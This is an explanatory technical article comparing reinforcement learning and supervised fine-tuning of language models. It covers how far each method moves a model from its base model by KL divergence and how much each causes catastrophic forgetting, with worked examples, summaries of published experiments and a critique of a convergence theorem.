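# Telling reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning by distance from the base model and forgetting

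## The two training methods and the two measurements

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then train it further for particular purposes, a stage called fine-tuning or post-training. The two main methods for that stage are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability that the model produces the example answers it is given. RL scores answers that the model itself has written and raises the probability of those that score well.

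Either method can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) both reported that RL does less of this damage than SFT for a similar improvement on the new task, and that it leaves the model closer to its starting point. If that held generally, it might be possible to tell from a finished model which method trained it. Whether it holds depends on what "closer" and "damage" mean, and papers don't always use these terms in the same way.

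### How each method changes the model

π(y|x) is the probability that a model assigns to answer y after prompt x. Researchers call π a policy, the RL term for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The starting model, π0, is the model before the fine-tuning under study. In most of these experiments, π0 is an "instruct" model such as Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which has already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

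SFT needs a set of prompts with an answer to each. Training drives down the loss

L_SFT(π) = −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from an outside source πβ.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. For a single example answer y*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the loss as −Σ log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t), where t runs over the tokens. At every position the model receives the example's earlier tokens, rather than tokens it generated itself, and the update pushes it towards the example's next token. The example answers often come from a stronger model. Shenfeld and colleagues took their worked maths solutions from DeepSeek R1, sampling up to 16 per problem and keeping one that reached the right final answer. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as their source.

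The RL loss looks almost the same:

L_RL(π) = −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π itself.

The factor A is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than other answers to the same prompt. RL makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, whereas SFT only makes its training answers more probable. The methods also differ in where those answers come from. Training is on-policy when the current model generates the answers, with new ones generated as the model changes. SFT on someone else's answers is off-policy.

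RL and SFT are less distinct than their names suggest. If A is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the RL loss becomes the SFT loss on the model's own correct answers. The two methods then differ only in who wrote the training text and when. Chen and colleagues include an intermediate case called Self-SFT, in which π0 answers all the prompts once, a filter removes the wrong answers, and ordinary SFT runs on the rest. Those answers are on-policy at the first update and slightly less so at each later one. RL is not perfectly on-policy in practice either. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the theory assumes answers from the exact current model, while working systems tolerate answers from a slightly older one because strict synchronisation slows training substantially.

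The RL algorithm in most of these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on a second network, the critic, to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each advantage from the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

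If one of four answers is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing. GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model, and it usually adds a penalty for distance from a reference model, typically π0. That penalty matters here because it is partly why a model trained with it stays close to the reference. Shenfeld and colleagues left the penalty out and sampled 64 answers per prompt, using a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept a small penalty in their main runs.

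### KL divergence as a distance

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the result. Take a prompt with three possible answers, of which A is wrong and B and C are both right, and two fine-tuned models, M and N, that each answer correctly 90 per cent of the time:

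| | Starting model π0 | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answer B (right) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Answer C (right) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 0 | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0 | 0.37 | 1.36 |

For M, KL(π0‖π) is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.72) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.18) = 0.51, using natural logarithms. Model M kept the starting model's four-to-one ratio of B to C and only moved probability off the wrong answer, while model N reversed the ratio. The two models have the same accuracy, but KL in either direction distinguishes them. The direction still matters because KL(π0‖π) is most sensitive to answers that were likely under the starting model and are very unlikely under the new one, while KL(π‖π0) is most sensitive to answers that are likely under the new model and were very unlikely under the starting one.

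"Forward KL" has two meanings in these papers. Shenfeld and colleagues use it for KL(π0‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task. This measures distance from the starting model, which is what "distance" means below unless stated otherwise. Chen and colleagues, and Lambert after them, use it for KL(π*‖π), where π* is an ideal policy that training aims at. SFT minimises forward KL in this second sense, because the SFT loss equals KL(π*‖π) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Reading that claim with Shenfeld and colleagues' definition would wrongly imply that SFT minimises the distance from π0. For example, if the example answers in the table are always C, KL(π*‖π) is 0.22 for model N and 1.71 for model M, so N is closer to π* even though it is farther from π0.

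The meaning of π* also changes. In the analysis of SFT, π* is the source of the example answers. In the analysis of RL with a distance penalty of strength β, it is the starting model reweighted by reward, π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and RL minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*). Model M is exactly this reweighted policy when β is about 0.46. The equivalence between RL and minimising this divergence requires β > 0, so it does not directly cover runs like those of Shenfeld and colleagues, which had no penalty.

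### Estimating the distance from text

Answers can be any length, so KL divergence can't be computed by summing over all of them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the standard way to estimate KL(P‖Q), which is to sample answers y from P, compute the probability of each under both models, and average log P(y) − log Q(y). Estimating KL(π0‖π) therefore requires text from the starting model. The KL penalty in RL training uses text from the model being trained, so a KL figure in a training log normally estimates the opposite direction, KL(π‖π0).

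The sampled average approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but it is noisy. For model M in the table, a single sample from π0 gives 1.61 half the time (answer A) and −0.59 the other half (B or C), although the true value is 0.51 and no KL divergence can be negative. A popular correction adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each term, which changes the two outcomes to 0.81 and 0.21 and leaves their average the same. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this version more accurate than the plain average at small sample sizes in a toy problem. Amini and colleagues show that this improvement isn't guaranteed in general and that the corrected version's variance can grow without bound. Their own method, which anyone with both models can use, compares the models' full next-token distributions at each position of the sampled text and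 never has higher variance than the plain average.

The unit is a larger source of confusion, because a paper may use "KL" for either the divergence per token or the divergence over a whole answer. Tang and Munos explain that the KL divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. For answers of a fixed length, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this as the length times the average divergence per token. A drift of 0.05 per token is therefore a drift of 20 over a 400-token answer.

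Chen and colleagues estimate KL(π0‖π) from 100 evaluation examples and report values from 0.4 to 1,254.7. The highest values only make sense as totals over long answers, because a per-token average that large would imply absurdly small probabilities. The values are also hard to compare across tasks. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 48.4 after SFT on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Because the GRPO value is higher, a cut-off that assigns lower values to reinforcement learning can't classify both correctly.

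Within one task, KL(π0‖π) has the practical advantage that answer lengths don't depend on which finished model is being measured, because the text is sampled from π0. With KL(π‖π0), the text is sampled from π, so a model that has become wordier can look more distant just because its answers are longer.

The measured distance also depends on the choice of prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues use prompts from the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses prompts from the older tasks that the model may have forgotten, which is closer to measuring the forgetting itself.

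### Forgetting, gain and matched performance

Damage and improvement are both differences in accuracy. Write Acc(π, T) for the share of correct answers that a model gives on task T. Following Chen and colleagues, for a new task T and M other tasks T′1 to T′M,

new-task gain = Acc(π, T) − Acc(π0, T)

forgetting = (1/M) Σ [Acc(π0, T′j) − Acc(π, T′j)].

Joshi and colleagues use the same quantities but reverse the subtraction for the old tasks, so their tables show forgetting with a minus sign in front of the symbol. Forgetting is negative when training on one task improves the others.

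The average depends heavily on which old tasks it includes. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss after fine-tuning fell on tasks where the model must write out a response (code, mathematics, following formatting instructions, refusing harmful requests), while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag stayed comparatively steady. Four of the six old-task benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used for language models are multiple-choice. Forgetting scores, like KL values, are therefore hard to compare across papers. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that a fall in accuracy may overstate the loss if the model still has the ability but has picked up the new task's answer format.

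Forgetting and distance mean little without the gain on the new task. A model trained with a learning rate of zero shows no forgetting and no distance because it learns nothing, and a barely trained SFT model would look very conservative. Distance also rises with accuracy. If model M in the table improved from 90 to 99 per cent correct while keeping its four-to-one split between B and C, its KL(π0‖π) would rise from 0.51 to 1.61. That is farther than model N at 90 per cent, although M's way of solving the task has not changed. This is why models need to be compared at matched performance, meaning equal or nearly equal accuracy on the new task.

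The studies differ in how they control for how much each method learned, and not all of them succeed. Chen and colleagues mostly compare fixed training recipes. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IFEval, a test of instruction following, SFT gained 25.2 points and GRPO 18.4, so SFT may have forgotten more partly because it learned more. On Countdown, GRPO gained 60.4 points and SFT only 25.5. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and plotted new-task accuracy against old-task accuracy. They then traced each method's Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model from the same method beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. To draw the curve, they kept only models within two accuracy points of the frontier.

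This fairly compares the best each method can do, but it is less useful for judging a model of unknown origin, whose developers may never have looked for the best trade-off. Joshi and colleagues found that SFT runs with nearly equal gains can differ widely in forgetting, depending on ordinary settings such as the learning rate.

### From two groups to one model

Suppose someone has a starting model and two models trained from it that solve a new task equally well. RL produced one and SFT the other, but the training records are gone. Can that person tell which is which by measuring how far each model is from the starting model and how much it has forgotten of older tasks?

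If RL models were reliably closer to the base model on average than supervised fine-tuned models, it would be sensible to guess that the closer of two models is the RL one. Someone with only one finished model can't make that comparison, and the model's distance may fall where the two groups overlap. Similarly, men are taller than women on average, but a height of 170 centimetres doesn't settle whether a person is a man or a woman. Testing a single model therefore requires knowing how widely distances vary within each group, as well as the group averages, and how often a given cut-off would assign a model to the wrong method.

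## The measured gap at similar task performance

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best runs of each method, mainly on one small language model, while Chen and colleagues applied one recipe per method to four models. Their evidence on forgetting is stronger than their evidence on distance. Some of the distance evidence comes from RL runs with an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model.

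### The best runs of each method

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on three tasks: maths problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and a tool-use task in which the model picks a software function and fills in its arguments. RL and SFT used the same prompts. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 supplied correct answers to 96 per cent of the maths problems, and GPT-4o to all of the chemistry ones. Six benchmarks measured forgetting: MMLU, IFEval, two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), TruthfulQA (resisting popular misconceptions) and HumanEval (programming).

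They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. They placed the can at 100 starting positions. For SFT, they used ten successful attempts per position from RT-1, another robot model. For RL, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each round of training, and they updated it with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, according to which attempts succeeded. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at opening and closing drawers.

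As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly flat. SFT did worst on maths, where even small gains came with a sharp loss of older abilities. On chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old abilities while its new-task accuracy was modest, then lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. So even for one model and one task, the size of the gap depends on the new-task accuracy at which the two methods are compared.

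These results describe each method's Pareto frontier, and comparing best runs favours the method with more attempts. The published settings allow 80 combinations for SFT (five learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, one or two passes through the data, and four batch sizes) and only 10 for RL, which takes far more compute per run. RL's lead therefore doesn't come from having had more attempts.

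The frontier doesn't show how much ordinary runs vary. Suppose three SFT models all reach 70 per cent on the new task and average 60, 57 and 45 per cent on the old ones. If the frontier passes through 60, the two-point filter removes the other two models, and the exponential curve that the researchers fit to the remaining points runs close to 60. The filter would also remove an RL run that went badly and forgot a great deal, which is the kind of run that someone judging by forgetting would mistake for SFT. The curves also don't show how much the result would change with a different random seed.

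Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT half of the chemistry experiment on 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5. The larger models started with better general abilities but, like the smaller model, lost them as their chemistry improved. The researchers did no matching RL runs, so the results show that SFT still causes forgetting at larger sizes but don't measure the gap between SFT and RL at those sizes.

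*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a separate comparison on the same 3B model with scientific questions. SFT learned the task faster than RL and forgot more. Stopping both methods after the same amount of training would therefore compare models that had learned the task to different degrees.

### One recipe across several models

Chen and colleagues trained two Llama models (1B and 8B) and two Qwen models (1.5B and 7B) for two passes through the data. Each run had one target task (IFEval, MMLU or Countdown), and they measured forgetting on the other two, on competition mathematics, and on two safety tests of how a model handles harmful requests and attempts to trick it into answering them. For SFT, they kept only answers from the larger Llama model that passed the check used as the RL reward, so both methods had the same standard of correctness.

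The table below shows the results for the two larger models. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
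| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Few of these pairs match closely on the new task, but the mismatch matters more in some rows than in others. On MMLU, Llama gained more from GRPO than from SFT, and it lost nothing elsewhere with GRPO but 38.5 points with SFT. On Countdown, both models also gained more and lost less with GRPO. Learning less of the new task can't explain RL's smaller losses in these rows, because the models learned more with RL.

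On IFEval, SFT's larger gains could explain some of its extra forgetting. This is a serious possibility for Qwen, where SFT lost only 5.6 points, but less plausible for Llama, where SFT lost 27.8.

In two of the table's comparisons, SFT and RL produced similar gains on the target task, but SFT caused far more forgetting. On MMLU, Qwen gained 9.4 points with SFT and 8.4 with GRPO, and lost 14.6 points to forgetting with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO. On Countdown, Qwen gained 10.4 points with SFT and 11.9 with REINFORCE, and lost 29.2 points to forgetting with SFT and none with REINFORCE.

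The two methods also overlap in the table. Llama lost 7.7 points after REINFORCE training on IFEval, while Qwen lost only 5.6 after SFT on the same task. RL caused less forgetting than SFT within each model, but a single cut-off for both models would misclassify at least one of these two runs.

Joshi and colleagues supply a closer match for IFEval. They reran the two Llama models on IFEval and MMLU, using three random seeds for each setting:

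| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 8.7 | 0.1 |

The 8B models differ by only about one point on IFEval, but SFT lost 24 points more than GRPO outside IFEval. The standard deviation of the points lost across seeds was below 0.8 in every row, so random variation between runs of these recipes can't explain gaps of 20 points or more. In the 8B run on MMLU, GRPO forgot very little even without a distance penalty.

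The reruns confirm the forgetting under this SFT recipe, but they don't show that SFT has to cause this much. For the 8B model, Joshi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 from the training script that Chen and colleagues released, which is ten times the rate given in the published paper. The difference matters because gentler SFT settings closed much of the gap in the same reruns.

Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, a task of combining a few numbers to reach a target, because the released SFT examples contain only answers, with no reasoning. The prompt includes an instruction to think before answering, and RL left the model free to do so because it rewarded only a correct final equation. GRPO's much larger gain on Countdown may therefore come as much from the missing reasoning in the SFT examples as from the difference between RL and SFT.

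A test of ordinary conversation suggests that the style of the examples can take over a model's behaviour elsewhere too. Chen and colleagues ran the larger models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to one from GPT-4. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | New task | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 41.6 | IFEval | 23.5 | 43.1 |
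| | | MMLU | 11.6 | 41.2 |
| | | Countdown | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.5 | IFEval | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| | | MMLU | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| | | Countdown | 0.4 | 34.6 |

GRPO barely affected conversation, while SFT on Countdown reduced Llama's win rate to zero. This doesn't show that Llama had lost all the knowledge it needed for a conversation, because it may have been answering everything in the terse form of its arithmetic examples. Someone trying to infer the training method could still detect this change, but it would reflect the examples as well as SFT.

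### How far the models moved

The chemistry experiment gives the cleanest comparison of distance. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against its KL divergence from the starting model. GRPO reached the same accuracy as SFT with a much smaller KL, even though these runs had no distance penalty. However, the experiment covers only one task and one 3B model.

Chen and colleagues measured distance on all three tasks for their two smallest models. Each cell below gives KL(π0‖π) and, in brackets, the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own correct answers.

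| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) | 2.6 (1.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) | 4.1 (0.3) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 (25.3) | 1,254.7 (24.2) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) | 0.4 (0.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

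GRPO has the lowest KL in all six rows. The nearer of the two SFT models is about 7 to 24 times as far from the starting model as the GRPO model is. In every row, picking the closest of the three models to the starting model would identify the RL model.

The order of GRPO and Self-SFT can reverse when the starting models differ, as it does across tasks. On MMLU, GRPO moved Llama by 4.1, while Self-SFT moved Qwen by 3.0.

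The distance penalty makes the table harder to interpret. These GRPO runs maximised the reward minus 0.05 times KL(π‖π0). As Chen and colleagues write this objective, a model with KL(π‖π0) above 20 would score worse than the starting model even if it answered every question correctly, because the reward can't exceed 1. The SFT runs had no such limit. GRPO software often averages the penalty over tokens, which would make the limit much looser, and the table measures KL in the other direction. It is therefore hard to say how much closer to the starting model the penalty kept these models, but it did push towards the smaller distance that the table reports as RL's advantage.

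Chen and colleagues tested GRPO without the KL penalty and found similar gains and forgetting, except for the Llama models on IFEval. This is good evidence that RL's low forgetting doesn't generally depend on the penalty. They compared accuracy but not KL, so the result doesn't settle whether RL's smaller distance from the base model depends on it. The unpenalised chemistry runs make it unlikely that the penalty created the whole distance gap, but they can't show how large the gap would have been without it for these models and tasks.

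Unequal learning could also affect the distances. The reruns by Joshi and colleagues, which include the 1B Llama model, give some idea of how much. On MMLU, GRPO gained twice as much as SFT, so its shorter distance is unlikely to come from having learned less. On IFEval, GRPO gained about five points less than SFT, which could explain some of the difference in distance, but probably not a gap as large as a KL of 2.6 for GRPO against 61.1 for SFT.

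### Several tasks in sequence

Developers often train a model on one task after another, and each new round can damage what the model learned in the last one. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text. They trained it on seven kinds of questions about images, including science diagrams, geometry problems and pathology slides.

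Forgetting here is the drop from a task's best score during the sequence to its score at the end. Averaged over the seven tasks, SFT lost 10.4 points and GRPO lost 2.3. The clearest matched case is ScienceQA, a set of science questions that both methods learned almost equally well before later training interfered. SFT fell from 95.2 per cent to 76.1 by the end of the sequence, while GRPO fell from 95.6 to 93.0.

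The two methods' scores are less similar on other tasks. On the pathology questions, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8 to 62.2 per cent, while GRPO reached only 41.3. GRPO's higher average at the end of the sequence (60.0 per cent against 54.0) therefore combines better retention with worse learning on at least one task.

Lai and colleagues also tested general knowledge and reasoning after the whole sequence. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, the starting model scored 52.1 per cent. SFT lowered this to 40.1, while GRPO raised it to 54.2. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 47.5 to 30.6, while GRPO raised it to 48.3.

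But another RL algorithm, ReMax, did much worse. Like GRPO, it trains on the model's own answers, and it differs mainly in how it decides whether an answer is better than expected. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5 to 35.4, close to the 33.2 of a model that Lai and colleagues trained by SFT on all seven tasks at once. When they told the models to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, ReMax's score rose slightly, from 40.0 to 41.0. An RL model can therefore score about the same as an SFT model or the base model on the same benchmark, depending on the prompt.

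On geometry, the starting model scored 37.7 per cent and the SFT model scored 20.2. A GRPO model trained to answer without reasoning also fell, to 23.8, while the usual GRPO model, which wrote out its reasoning, scored 38.4. Some of the apparent damage from SFT may again come from the examples, which teach a model to give short answers to problems that need several steps.

The pattern held in smaller checks with other models. In a sequence of three tasks, a 3B model lost 4.4 points with SFT and 0.4 with GRPO, and a newer 8B model lost 7.1 with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO. A text-only 7B model trained on school maths and medical questions lost 10.4 or 8.7 points with SFT, depending on which task came first, and 1.8 or 1.2 with GRPO.

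All of these are single runs, because one pass through the seven tasks takes about 150 GPU-hours. The RL runs also used a small distance penalty (coefficient 0.01). When Lai and colleagues removed it, GRPO's final average was almost the same (59.5 per cent), but training became unstable on the later tasks and they had to restart it several times from the end of the previous task. The 59.5 per cent therefore comes only from the attempts that worked. With reasoning prompts, the unpenalised model's score also fell from 86.6 to 74.2 per cent on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in an image.

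### Larger models

The gap also appears in a 14B model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths alone. The SFT runs used answers from Qwen3-32B, with or without its long "thinking" mode, and the RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The averages below are accuracies in per cent. The non-reasoning tests cover conversation, instruction following, common sense about time, and recognising false statements.

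| Model | Maths | Non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking answers | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT, non-thinking answers | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The SFT model trained on thinking answers came within four points of the GRPO model on maths but lost more than half of its non-reasoning score, while the GRPO model's non-reasoning score rose. Huan and colleagues also found that KL divergence from the starting model was lower after GRPO than after SFT, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. This is one of the few cases that show both claimed signs of RL, less forgetting and a smaller distance from the base model, at fairly similar task performance.

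SFT made the model worse at some tasks outside maths but better at planning. Its score on the planning test ACPBench rose from 10.7 per cent to 68.6 with thinking answers, above GRPO's 65.4.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same source of maths data with Qwen3-14B-Base and added a model from another family, Gemma-3-12B-IT. SFT again caused broad forgetting. It was worse for Gemma, which declined on every kind of task outside maths, while Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tests. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, which came from a larger Qwen model and so suited the smaller Qwen better than they suited Gemma.

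In this study, RL with GRPO improved maths in both models but lowered scores on some other tasks, and the same training data moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many of them. The SFT-trained Qwen beat the RL-trained versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A loss on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of SFT, even when the average loss across many benchmarks is larger after SFT than after RL.

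These experiments all start both methods from the same model, whereas publicly released models differ in much more than their training method. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that those trained with RL transferred their maths gains to other tasks better than those trained with SFT. To allow for different amounts of learning, they divided each model's relative change on other tasks by its relative change on maths. This index can mislead when the maths gain is small. In their own 14B experiment, the SFT model trained on non-thinking answers scored far worse on the index for non-reasoning tasks than the one trained on thinking answers (−250 against −41), although its average accuracy on those tasks was higher.

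Public SFT models can forget a great deal. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models, including 16 popular ones for maths and coding, with their starting models. General abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. The paper's own model for estimating the nutritional content of meals answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. But the maths models also rose from 11.3 to 56.0 per cent on a competition exam. Without RL models that started from the same models and improved as much, we can't tell how much of the 33-point drop RL would have avoided.

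## Why on-policy training should stay close

The comparisons so far cover a handful of training recipes, mostly on small models, so we need a reason to expect the same gap elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that RL stays close to its starting point because it trains on answers the model already gives. It improves the model by making the good answers more common, whereas SFT can teach answers the model would almost never have given. They also state a theorem that RL converges to the KL-minimal policy, which is the one closest to the starting model among all policies that solve the task. The general idea holds up better than the theorem, which rests on assumptions that language models don't meet.

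### The closest policy that is always right

Suppose a model has to name an even digit. The starting model gives the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and it spreads the other 0.50 equally over the odd digits, so it is right half the time. (This is a simplified version of a toy task that Shenfeld and colleagues used, in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit that is even or odd to match.)

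One way to get a model that is always right is to sample from the starting model and throw away the wrong answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. The answers that remain follow the starting model's probabilities divided by 0.5, which gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Other policies are just as accurate but lie farther away:

| Policy | KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|
| Starting model's correct answers, in the same ratios | 0.69 |
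| Every even digit equally often | 1.03 |
| Always 4 | 1.20 |
| Always 0 | 3.00 |

The first lemma in the proof is that no fully accurate policy can beat rejection sampling. Let S be the set of correct answers and π0(S) the starting model's chance of giving one of them. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π0(·|S)) − ln π0(S),

where π0(·|S) is the starting model with the wrong answers removed. The last term is the same for every q. The other term is zero only if q matches π0(·|S) exactly. For the policy that always says 4 it is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is the difference between 1.20 and 0.69.

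The formula also gives the smallest possible distance, −ln π0(S). If the base model succeeds half the time, this is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it is about 6.9. So even an ideal on-policy method has to move far from a base model that is bad at the task, and interpreting a trained model's distance from the base requires knowing how well the base did on that task.

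### From filtering to reinforcement learning

The second step connects this filtering to RL. Write J for the current policy's average reward, which is its success rate when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient that RL follows is

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π,

which equals J × E[∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π(·|S).

The second form is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by the success rate. Each RL update therefore pulls the model towards its own answer distribution, restricted to correct answers. The next answers come from the updated model, so this target changes after each update.

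Shenfeld and colleagues describe training as alternating between two steps. The first finds the always-correct distribution q_t closest to the current policy π_t. The second finds the policy π_{t+1} that minimises KL(q_t‖π) among those the model can represent. This is a version of expectation–maximisation, and they use known convergence results for it to conclude that training ends at the fully accurate policy with the lowest KL(π‖π0) that the model can represent.

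If a model could represent any distribution and completed the second operation exactly, it would reach its target in one round. In the digit example, its probabilities would go straight to 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Further rounds matter only when the model can't match its target in one.

### What the proof assumes

The argument requires a binary reward because it depends on dividing answers into correct and incorrect. It therefore doesn't directly cover rewards like the one Lai and colleagues used, which gave 90% of the credit for accuracy and 10% for format.

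The policies must form an exponential family, meaning that each answer's log-probability is a linear function of the parameters, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A model with a separate adjustable score for every answer meets this condition, but a neural network generally doesn't, because its scores depend nonlinearly on its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may prevent exact convergence, and present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency in practical RL.

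The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer a nonzero probability, and that at least one of these policies is always right. Taken literally, these two conditions conflict, because a policy that is always right gives wrong answers zero probability. The result only makes sense as a limit that the model approaches as its error rate falls to zero.

Finally, each round must minimise KL(q_t‖π) exactly, or leave errors that add up to a finite total over all of training. Single gradient steps fail this condition even for the simplest model, which has one free score per answer. A complete minimisation could bring KL(q_t‖π) to zero for this model, but a small step leaves it at no less than −ln J, which is roughly the model's error rate once that rate is low. With steps of a fixed size, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps,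 and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite.

### Where ordinary gradient ascent ends up

That simple model is also easy to follow to the end of training. Its scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raising the average reward changes the logit of answer y at the rate

∂J/∂θ_y = π(y)(R(y) − J).

At the start of the digit example, this is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for digit 4 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for digit 0. The logit for 4 therefore rises six times as fast, whereas equal increases would preserve the ratio of the two digits' probabilities. As 4 becomes more common, its advantage over the other even digits grows.

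If training continues in small steps until the model is right 90 per cent of the time, 4 makes up 91 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 60 per cent for the KL-minimal policy. The model's KL(π‖π0) is then 0.59, while the KL-minimal policy with the same accuracy has 0.37. In the limit, the model always outputs 4 and its KL(π‖π0) is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for the KL-minimal policy that is always right.

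Cheng and colleagues note the same behaviour in their mathematical model of RL, where training without a distance penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this happening in GRPO, using a small softmax model with three correct answers. The more likely correct answers appear in more of the samples and so receive larger updates, until nearly all the probability is on the one that was most likely at the start.

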